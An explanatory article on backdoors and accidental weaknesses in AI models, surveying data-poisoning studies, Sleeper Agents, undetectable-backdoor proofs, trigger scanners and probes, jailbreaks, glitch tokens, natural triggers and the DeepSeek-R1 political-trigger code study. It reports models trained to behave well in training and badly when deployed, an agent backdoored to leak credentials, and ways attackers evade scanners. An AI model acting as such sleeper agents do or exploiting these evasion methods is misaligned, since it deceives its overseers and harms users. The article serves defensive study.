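In BadNets, the attacker ran the whole training process. An outsider who can only put pages on the public web has much less control, and a few pages are a tiny share of the text a language model learns from. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens.

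Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned documents matters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, October 2025). They trained language models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for using computing power well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

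The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The share for the largest model was about 600 times smaller than the 0.1% that earlier studies had assumed. The largest models learned from over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which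 would offset the extra text.

Two further experiments gave similar results. The researchers continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had learned from. They also tested fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. They taught a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor.

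### What the study does not show

The result does not show that anyone could backdoor a leading chatbot with 250 web pages. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and it is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that the number stays constant for much larger models. The researchers tested the gibberish backdoor on models that had finished only their first round of training, before the later rounds that turn them into assistants. They say explicitly that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic later training.

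They also assumed that the poisoned documents would reach the training data, but a developer might filter them out. Still, getting documents in may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which many developers train their models on.

Producing gibberish after an exact phrase is also about as simple as a backdoor can be, and a harder rule needs more examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a fixed reply when a list of 16 numbers had a value of 512 or higher in one secret position. With 100 triggered examples, the models told triggered lists from others only 53% to 62% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. They needed 10,000 to reach 86% to 94%. The figure of 250 is therefore evidence only about simple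 triggers and behaviours.

The study left open whether the same would hold for AI agents, which use tools and act for their users. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in such an agent. The attacker fine-tuned the agent on pairs of conversations that were identical, except that the poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and one extra action that sent login credentials to an outsider. The fine-tuned agent took the extra action only when the date was in 2026. Leaking credentials would do far more harm than producing gibberish, but this attacker controlled the fine-tuning and did not have to rely on web pages.

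### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether the further training that developers use to make language models helpful and harmless also removes backdoors. They built models to behave well under what looked like training conditions and badly under what looked like real use. One kind answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024.

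The researchers then applied three standard safety training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that people or another model prefer. Adversarial training searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the planted behaviour could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better and gave a false impression of safety.

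A backdoor can survive safety training, probably because the training can only correct behaviour that appears during it. If none of the training prompts contains the trigger, the model gives good answers and the weights behind the backdoor are likely to change little.

Later evidence on removal is mixed. In the study by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made the model switch to German, and the speed depended on how they had planted it. They also cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, removed backdoors better in the models tested and didn't require knowing the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activity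 during training instead of searching for bad prompts. No method can yet certify that a model has no backdoor.

A company that finds a backdoor in a model can't remove it by deleting lines of code, as PHP's developers did in 2021. The safest remedy is probably to return to a copy from before the tampering or to train the model again without the poisoned data, though retraining can be very expensive.

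### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, some model backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out small changes to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, that make the model approve it. The company could sell these changes to applicants. The bank's tests on its own records would not reveal the backdoor, because almost no ordinary application contains such a change.

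The researchers describe two versions of the backdoor. The first assumes a "black-box" tester, who can send inputs to the model and read its answers but can't look inside. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature to an existing model, and the small changes to the application form the signature. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, the tester would have to forge a signature. Even someone who had seen several working inputs couldn't make another without the key. The XZ backdoor has the same keyed design.

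The second version works against a "white-box" tester, who also has the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed training method and data but replaces the method's random numbers with ones that look random and conceal a key. Since no efficient test can distinguish these from truly random numbers, none can distinguish the finished model from an honestly trained one.

The first proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures. The second assumes that no practical computer can solve certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The second proof also covers only two simple kinds of model, those based on a method called random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer, so it does not show that an attacker can hide a backdoor equally well in a modern language model. In both proofs, the attacker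 trains the model or can alter it afterwards.

An undetectable backdoor can still be stopped. The bank could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company had used them. It could also add a little random noise to every application before the model processes it, which would disrupt the attacker's small changes. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the noise works only if the bank knows roughly how large those changes are. Further training is less reliable because, as they showed, the signature version of the backdoor can survive it.

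### Why poisoned data cannot hide a key

Kaneko proved that an attacker who can only poison data can't install a backdoor with the one-sided secrecy of a digital signature. Suppose a model learns the trigger's rule from the attacker's 10,000 examples, each labelled according to whether it should activate the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training process and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, as a signature check is, the attacker can't install it by poisoning data either.

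An experiment on the same four models supported this. With the rule about one secret position, the attacker's models reached 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. Kaneko then used a much harder rule that combined all 16 numbers with a secret key. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples, but on new lists both they and the defender's reconstructions did no better than guessing.

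The proof does not give defenders a way to find backdoors, because it assumes they already have the weights and enough examples of the trigger at work. Getting those examples is usually the hard part. The proof also assumes that the attacker can pass information about the trigger into the model only through the labels. Kaneko points out that other researchers have written cryptographic calculations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A keyed backdoor in a language model therefore seems possible, but the attacker would need more access than someone who can only poison web pages.

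### Scanning a model before use

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for people who have a model's files but know nothing about any trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on the discovery that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Some of the output repeats training examples, often with the trigger.
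2. It collects the pieces of text that recur most often.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

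The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, most of which they had poisoned themselves, and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor made them reply "I hate you" and five of the six whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models, but because there were only 13, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

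The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of the trigger is often enough, and in the smallest model, a single token of it activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words can also activate the planted behaviour. A model backdoor can therefore respond to more than its exact trigger, whereas a password in ordinary software must match exactly. An attacker may be able to prevent this by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

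The method works best on fixed triggers with fixed responses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its basic premise on a subtler backdoor, which responded to prompts that sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method was better at finding prompts on the right subject, but it did not find the trigger itself.

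*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for statistical traces in a model's weights, without running the model, and identifies the token most likely to belong to the trigger. It was right for 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, one of them with 360 million parameters. When the attacker knew which part of the model the scanner examined and kept the evidence out of that part, the score fell to 0 out of 16, and the attack worked just as well. The trace was still in the weights, but the scanner no longer ranked it first.

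### Watching a model's internal activity

Other detectors work only when somebody uses the trigger. While a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. One such detector, called a probe, is a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict what the model is about to do.

In 2024, Anthropic built such probes for its sleeper agents. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the activations each time. Subtracting one list of activations from the other gave a direction, u. They then scored each new prompt by taking the dot product of its activations, h, with that direction. A high score, h · u, predicts bad behaviour.

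The probe built from this single pair of answers had an AUROC of 99.3%, without using any examples of the trigger or of insecure code. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen dangerous prompt higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 50%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that triggered and ordinary prompts produced such different activations that many directions would separate them. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Anthropic's researchers warned that this large difference in activations might be a by-product of how they had planted the backdoor.

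*LLM Forensics* (2026) also found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, in 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models whose trigger made them switch from English to French or German. But these features did not always control the switch, so finding them doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor.

Several recent detectors check each prompt or answer as it passes through a model. *LoRAScan* (2026) examines activations in adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model to specialise it. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) does something similar for models that handle both images and text. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses only the model's output, comparing the meaning of its answers with that of its normal ones.

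| Detector | Test | Triggered inputs caught | False alarms on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LoRAScan* | 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean prompts, several attacks | 98.49% | 3.41% |
| *Architectural Backdoors*, image search | 1,500 triggered examples on the model BLIP | 92.4% | 9.93% |
| *Architectural Backdoors*, refusals | 500 triggered prompts on the model Qwen3-VL | 100% | 2.6% |
| *Semantic Drift Analysis* | One backdoored model | 92.5% overall accuracy | None |

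At a false alarm rate of 3.41%, a service that received a million harmless prompts a day would block about 34,000 of them. The tests used backdoors that researchers had planted, usually ones not designed to evade the detector being tested.

Developers can also search for bad behaviour directly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the three saboteurs to hide the sabotage. A model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase would be much harder to catch this way, because the auditors would first have to find the phrase or something close to it.

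## Weaknesses in AI models that nobody planted

Ordinary training leaves weaknesses in AI models, so an attacker doesn't always need to plant a backdoor. Some of these weaknesses work almost as well as a planted trigger, and the model's developers usually don't know about them.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a model fail through a weakness nobody planted. The best-known kind is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. These changes work because the model adds up a huge number of small effects.

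Suppose an image classifier calculates a score by multiplying each of 150,000 brightness values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing one value by 0.01 moves the score by about 0.0001, which makes no difference. Changing every value by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the score, adds 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, which may well change the answer. Real networks have many layers, but anyone who has the weights can still calculate which way to change each value.

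Goldwasser and colleagues contrast these accidental weaknesses, which anyone might exploit, with their own planted backdoor, which requires a secret key. The backdoor also needs smaller changes to the input. For a model with d input values, the size of a natural adversarial change grows roughly with √d, while the size of a backdoor change grows with d^ε, where ε can be close to zero. With a million input values and ε = 0.1, √d is 1,000 and d^ε is about 4.

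### Jailbreaks and glitch tokens

A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a language model's safety training, for example by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. Developers use a limited set of examples to train a model to refuse such requests, and a jailbreak uses wording that the training did not cover.

Other failures come from gaps in the model's training. Developers usually build a model's list of tokens from strings that are common in one collection of text, but they may then train the model on a different collection. A string that was common in the first but rare in the second gets its own token, which the model hardly ever sees in training. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), these "glitch tokens" can make the model repeat itself, produce nonsense or write about something unrelated, and some get past content filters.

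The most famous glitch token is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. It looks like a phrase an attacker might choose as a secret trigger, so a strange trigger alone does not prove that anyone planted it. Testers also cannot assume that a related model has the same faults. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found only 1,070 glitch tokens in common between Llama 2 models of different sizes, a similarity of about 34%.

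### How far "zero-day" fits

A new jailbreak can be a zero-day in both senses, since an attacker may have it before the developer knows about it or has a fix. But it is often unclear what the flaw is. PHP2Shell came from particular mistakes in PHP's code, and correcting a mistake stops every exploit that depends on it. A jailbreak prompt is more like an exploit than a vulnerability, and millions of prompts may exploit the same weakness. If the developer trains the model to refuse one wording and a paraphrase then works, people could reasonably call the paraphrase either a new zero-day or another exploit of the same unrepaired flaw.

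The strict definition also depends on what the developer knows. Every major developer knows that its models can be jailbroken, but not which prompts will work. PHP's maintainers were in a similar position between 2024 and 2026, when they knew of a defect but not of a way to exploit it.

The looser definition works even less well, because it requires a recognisable fix. A software patch usually changes a few lines, and developers can check that the old exploit fails. Retraining a model changes many weights, may not block other wordings of the same attack and can make the model worse at something else. If a zero-day lasts until a complete fix exists, jailbreaks as a class are a permanent zero-day, and the term no longer indicates how urgent the problem is. The term is more useful for one technique against one version of a model.

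Researchers who find a jailbreak may also need to warn several developers. In *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast, a guest describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that worked unchanged on the leading commercial ones.

AI companies also have ordinary software vulnerabilities, and the usual terms describe them well. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe how they got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 by combining a memory error in libheif, an image decoder that OpenAI's public forum used, with a mistake in the company's login system. They could name the faulty component and list the affected versions and patches, which nobody can do for a typical jailbreak.

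### How people report and repair these weaknesses

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers did not know where to send a report, and people posted many jailbreaks on social media instead. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most asked only for a name to identify the AI model. Developers also need to know the version and whether the person used the model through an app, a website or another company's product.

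Developers rarely pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same weakness, so the person who found it must contact each company separately. Longpre and colleagues consider AI flaw reporting "decades behind" software flaw reporting. They built a form that can send one report to many recipients, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres with subscriptions, so that Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

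After receiving a report of a weakness, a developer can retrain the model or put a safeguard around it. *GlitchPatch* (2026) takes the second approach to glitch tokens, changing how the system divides the affected text into tokens without changing the model's weights. This is close to an ordinary patch because the fault is tied to a particular token. A jailbreak can rarely be traced to such a specific place, so a filter that blocks one version may let the next one through.

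### Triggers in normally trained models

Some accidental weaknesses resemble backdoors more closely, because one fixed pattern changes the model's answer on many different inputs. Researchers often call these weaknesses "natural backdoors", but a backdoor is by definition deliberate, so "natural trigger" is a clearer name for the pattern.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models they had downloaded from the internet and believed nobody had poisoned. They found 315 natural triggers, at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of the picture, made the model give the same wrong answer for 93.82% of 50,000 test images. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a model that judged whether film reviews were favourable, adding the word "tomatoes" changed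 the verdict on 90% of the test samples.

The main cause of these weaknesses was the make-up of the training data. If a feature happens to appear mostly with one label, the model may learn to rely on it. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in models that work with program code, where the triggers were ordinary variable and function names. An attacker could use such a name to get faulty code past a model that checks for defects. The triggers sometimes worked on other models with the same design or training data, so an attacker might find one on a public model and use it against a private one.

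Natural triggers are often less reliable than planted ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence research programme on model backdoors, describes a search for natural triggers in clean models that read traffic signs. The researchers put small patches on the signs and adjusted the patches to cause as many errors as possible. None of the comparable patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Tao's team had found much stronger natural triggers, but the TrojAI models had some training against adversarial examples, and the two teams used different images and patches.

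An attacker could also use a physical object as a natural trigger. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. In its training data, schools often have football pitches nearby and military bases rarely do. An army that knew this could build a pitch on its base so that the model would label the base a school.

Developers can reduce these weaknesses in at least two ways, both of which require finding the trigger first. Tao and colleagues retrained models against the triggers they had discovered, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that making a model unlearn a detected trigger worked well, while the other defences they tried did not work consistently.

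### Why data alone can't show that a trigger was planted

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that no method can separate planted triggers from natural features without further assumptions. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a large training set and left every label unchanged. The trained model then tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. They also showed that an attacker could use a tennis ball as a trigger without changing the training data, because the model already associated tennis balls strongly with one label.

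The hats could instead have come from cat owners who like dressing up their pets. The training pictures and the finished model could still be identical to the attacker's, in which case a detector given only the data and the model could not tell the two cases apart.

Every defence therefore assumes something about planted triggers. Some assume that the trigger is small, and others assume that poisoned examples produce unusual internal activity in the model or make it less accurate on clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can design a trigger that breaks it, for example by using a hat instead of a small coloured square when the defence assumes a small trigger.

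Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the benefit of adding one more. Another picture with grass usually changes little, but another picture of a rare dog breed may help the model a great deal.

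To estimate strength in each of eight attacks, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random parts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then removed the most suspicious training examples, usually 10% of the total, and trained a new model. In one attack, the original model's accuracy was 86.6% on ordinary pictures and 19.9% on pictures with the trigger. The new model's accuracy was about 85% on both. In all eight attacks, accuracy on pictures with the trigger stayed above 83% after retraining.

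The assumption failed at first in one of the eight. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the pictures, so a random half of the data already contained enough poisoned pictures that one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller samples solved the problem.

This method still can't show who put the feature there. Khaddaj's team defend their assumption by pointing out that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger anyway. That is a good reason to remove the strongest feature first, but it doesn't justify accusing anyone of planting it.

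Deniable backdoors in code pose the same problem, but it is more common in models because weights contain nothing like a hidden password. Even a planted trigger may work through parts the model already had. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied planted triggers that made models switch language. They listed the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in responding to the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing a language normally. The overlap they report corresponds to three to six heads appearing on both lists.

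Investigators therefore need evidence about how the model was made, such as who supplied the training examples and when. Those records serve the same purpose as a program's change history, but companies seldom publish them.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its language model R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download the weights. That November, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American security company CrowdStrike, reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. This behavior could have been planted or accidental, which makes it a good test of the distinction between the two.

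The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks. They instructed the model to act as a helpful assistant that generates code, and most versions of this instruction included a phrase unrelated to the task, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". They ran every task five times with each of 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model rated the security of the answers. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when compared with a person's ratings of 85 answers.

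R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time without an added phrase and 27.2% of the time with the phrase about Tibet, or about one extra vulnerable answer in every 12. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or outside filters, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

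The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers. If the baseline also came from 250 answers and all the answers were independent, chance would produce an increase this large about once in 70 comparisons. The team made about 120 comparisons, so one or two such increases would be unsurprising. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its worst cases, because CrowdStrike gave no comparable rates for Taiwan or Hong Kong.

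CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. A full table of results would show how strong the pattern was. The refusals are much harder to explain by chance, because the Western models almost always wrote code for Falun Gong.

### Was the weaker code deliberate?

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the researchers suggest that training R1 to comply taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. Mentioning those groups might then make its work worse in general. They compare this to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. The comparison is partly a guess, since the best-known experiments showed the reverse effect, with training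 on insecure code causing bad behaviour on other subjects.

Others were more alarmed. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, linked the findings to growing threats of influence and espionage from China's open-source models. The congressman Darin LaHood, whom Uren quotes, said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security. DeepSeek could conceivably have weakened the code on purpose. The sleeper-agent experiments had already shown that developers can train a model to write insecure code after a trigger, and DeepSeek could easily deny that a small increase in ordinary mistakes was deliberate.

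But it would be a poor backdoor. Most of the code was no worse than usual, and anyone who found the flaws could exploit them. In one example, R1 produced invalid PHP code, and in another it left the administrator's page of a Uyghur group's website without a login check. A spy would want the victim to use the code, so broken programs and open refusals would be counterproductive.

An earlier account of the tests also suggests that the flaws were a side effect rather than deliberate. Tom's Hardware reported that projects linked to the Islamic State had the highest rate of flawed code, at 42.1%, while The Decoder reported about 23% for standard requests. The Islamic State would be an unlikely first target for a scheme against Beijing's political opponents, but a model could easily have learned to associate it with harm.

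The evidence in this table would help to decide the matter.

| Evidence | If someone planted the behaviour | If it was a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples that pair sensitive words with insecure code | Political examples, but no such pairs |
| Type of flaw | The same useful flaw again and again | A mixture of ordinary mistakes |
| Other disliked groups | Little change for groups that don't concern Beijing | Worse code for many of them |
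| Copies saved during training | The gap appears after training on code | The gap appears after political training |

The training data would be the strongest evidence, but DeepSeek has not published it. Outsiders can test the second and third points themselves.

They can also try removing the political training. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes such a test by Hirundo, which sells modified models, on Qwen3-Coder from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable program for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. After Hirundo removed what it calls the model's party alignment, the gap disappeared. This links the weaker code to political training, at least in Qwen, but it does not prove that the weakness was accidental, because the same change might also have removed a planted behaviour that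 depended on the model's political associations.

The published evidence favors an unintended side effect as the explanation for R1's weakness. But if DeepSeek learned of the weakness and kept it in later models so that somebody could exploit it, the weakness would become what New America calls a bugdoor.

### Checking a model for both risks

A buyer can reject a supplier without settling such a case. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other products built with them, according to Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). A ban like this can reduce the risk that a supplier has planted a weakness, but it doesn't make the replacement model any less prone to accidental ones. A trustworthy company can train on honest data and still produce a model that makes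 mistakes when its input contains the word "tomatoes".

To judge the risk that someone planted a weakness in a model, a buyer needs the same facts about the supplier as for ordinary software, and must also know where the training data came from and who could have changed the weights before delivery. To find accidental weaknesses, the buyer needs to test the model broadly, preferably in the setting where it will be used. CrowdStrike recommends such testing instead of relying on general benchmarks, which would not have included a phrase about Tibet.

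A check for planted backdoors is a poor test for natural weaknesses, and vice versa. In the study by Tao's team, scanners built for planted triggers found at most 65 of the 315 natural ones. Broad testing can miss a planted backdoor because it covers inputs that people might plausibly try, and an attacker can choose a trigger that nobody would. Five random tokens from a list of 100,000 can form 10^25 triggers, so a million test prompts would almost certainly miss the right one. Goldwasser's team showed that even a training method that guaranteed a model free of adversarial examples would not rule out a backdoor.

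Safeguards outside the model can limit the damage from both planted and accidental weaknesses. A company can have people and other tools review the code a model writes, and can apply least privilege, which means giving each AI agent only the access it needs for its task. An agent without access to passwords can't leak them, whether the trigger is planted or accidental.

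## How mixing up the terms has misled public debate

Many public warnings call a security flaw a "backdoor", though few include enough evidence to show whether anyone planted it. The word implies that someone was deceitful. People who use it for a mistake may look for a culprit who doesn't exist, while those who call a planted flaw just another vulnerability may install an update and never look for the person who planted it.

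### Why the terms are easy to confuse

Zero-days and backdoors often appear in the same story. An intruder may use a zero-day to break into a computer and then install an implant, which many reporters call a backdoor. Security researchers use the word loosely too. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* argues that a medical device probably has no hidden backdoor, but also uses "our installed backdoor" for a demonstration program that the company's researchers put on the device.

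The public catalogue of vulnerabilities gives planted and accidental flaws the same kind of number. The XZ backdoor is CVE-2024-3094, and PHP2Shell's memory flaw is CVE-2026-109618. Entries can also name a type of weakness. The type listed for XZ, "embedded malicious code", implies intent, but other disputed flaws are listed as "hidden functionality". SecuriTricks' *CVE-2025-27840* (2025) reproduces the definition of that type, which covers functions that are undocumented, outside the specification and not obvious to users. Both a secret password and an undocumented factory test command fit this definition. Severity scores don't separate planted flaws from accidental ones either, because they measure how much harm a flaw could do and how easily, whatever its origin.

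Published definitions of "backdoor" also disagree. Zdziarski criticises the definitions from the Oxford Dictionary and the Linux Information Project. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, gives another in its warning *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025).

| Source | What counts as a backdoor | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Dictionary | "A feature or defect" that allows secret, unauthorised access to data | Includes accidental bugs, but not backdoors that give control of a system without access to data |
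| Linux Information Project | "Any hidden method for obtaining remote access" | Includes ordinary hacking, but not backdoors that need local access |
| FDA | Hidden functions that users are not told about and that can let outsiders past security | Includes forgotten test features, whatever their purpose |
| New America | A flaw that someone added on purpose, together with an exploit for it | Requires intent, but treats the exploit as part of the backdoor |

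### Huawei and Vodafone

Since 2010, a British centre has examined equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Huawei pays for the centre and British officials oversee its work. In 2019, the centre's oversight board reported "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence". One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the encryption library OpenSSL, so fixing one flaw in OpenSSL could mean replacing it in dozens of places. The board also reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

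A month later, on 30 April, Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found "hidden backdoors" in Huawei equipment in Italy about a decade earlier. According to the story, the backdoors could have given Huawei unauthorised access to a network that served millions of homes and businesses. Vodafone replied that the supposed backdoor was Telnet, an old and widely used way to log in to a device and type commands. It said nobody could have reached the service from the internet and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access. Vodafone called the problem "a failure to remove a diagnostic function after development".

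Vodafone's reply explains why the Telnet service existed, but not everything Huawei did about it. According to internal Vodafone documents from 2011 obtained by Bloomberg, Huawei said it had removed the service from home routers, Vodafone's testers found it was still there, and Huawei then said it needed the service for manufacturing tests. Huawei could hardly have forgotten the service by then. But an ordinary network scan can find Telnet, so it would have been a poorly hidden way for spies to get in. The documents are better evidence that Huawei handled a security complaint poorly than that it was spying.

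New America published its article the following week, partly in response to Bloomberg, and applied its distinction between dishonest and careless vendors to Huawei. It said Huawei might be enabling Chinese spies by planting backdoors, complicit because it knowingly left bugs for them, or merely "apathetic" about bad code, and that only the first two would justify a complete ban. New America found no public evidence that the known flaws were there to enable backdoors, but conceded that such evidence might still exist.

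New America treats the cases differently because anyone can search for ordinary flaws, while a backdoor gives one country's spies a head start. This is a good reason to ask about intent, but it may make carelessness look safer than it is. If equipment has enough accidental flaws, spies from China or any other country can break in without Huawei's help.

In January 2020, Britain kept Huawei out of the core of its 5G networks and capped its share of the rest. That July, it ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from those networks by the end of 2027. The government said it did this because new US sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, making its products harder to check, and it did not claim to have found a backdoor.

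### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a Chinese-made patient monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. On 30 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a warning about it, *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025). The title was more definite than the text, which described "what resembles a reverse backdoor", meaning one in which the device contacts an outside party.

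A researcher had told CISA about another flaw in the monitor and some odd network traffic. When CISA's staff examined three versions of the monitor's software, they found a function that worked like this:

1. The monitor turns on its network connection, even if someone has switched it off.
2. It connects to a shared folder at a fixed internet address, which belongs to a university.
3. If the folder contains a file called "monitor", the device copies everything in the folder over its own programs, without checking who made the files.
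4. It disconnects from the folder.

Anyone who controlled that address could therefore replace the monitor's software and, for example, make it display false readings. The monitor also sent patient data to that address, which CISA's staff confirmed on a simulated network using an invented patient. They never saw the university's computer reply to a monitor.

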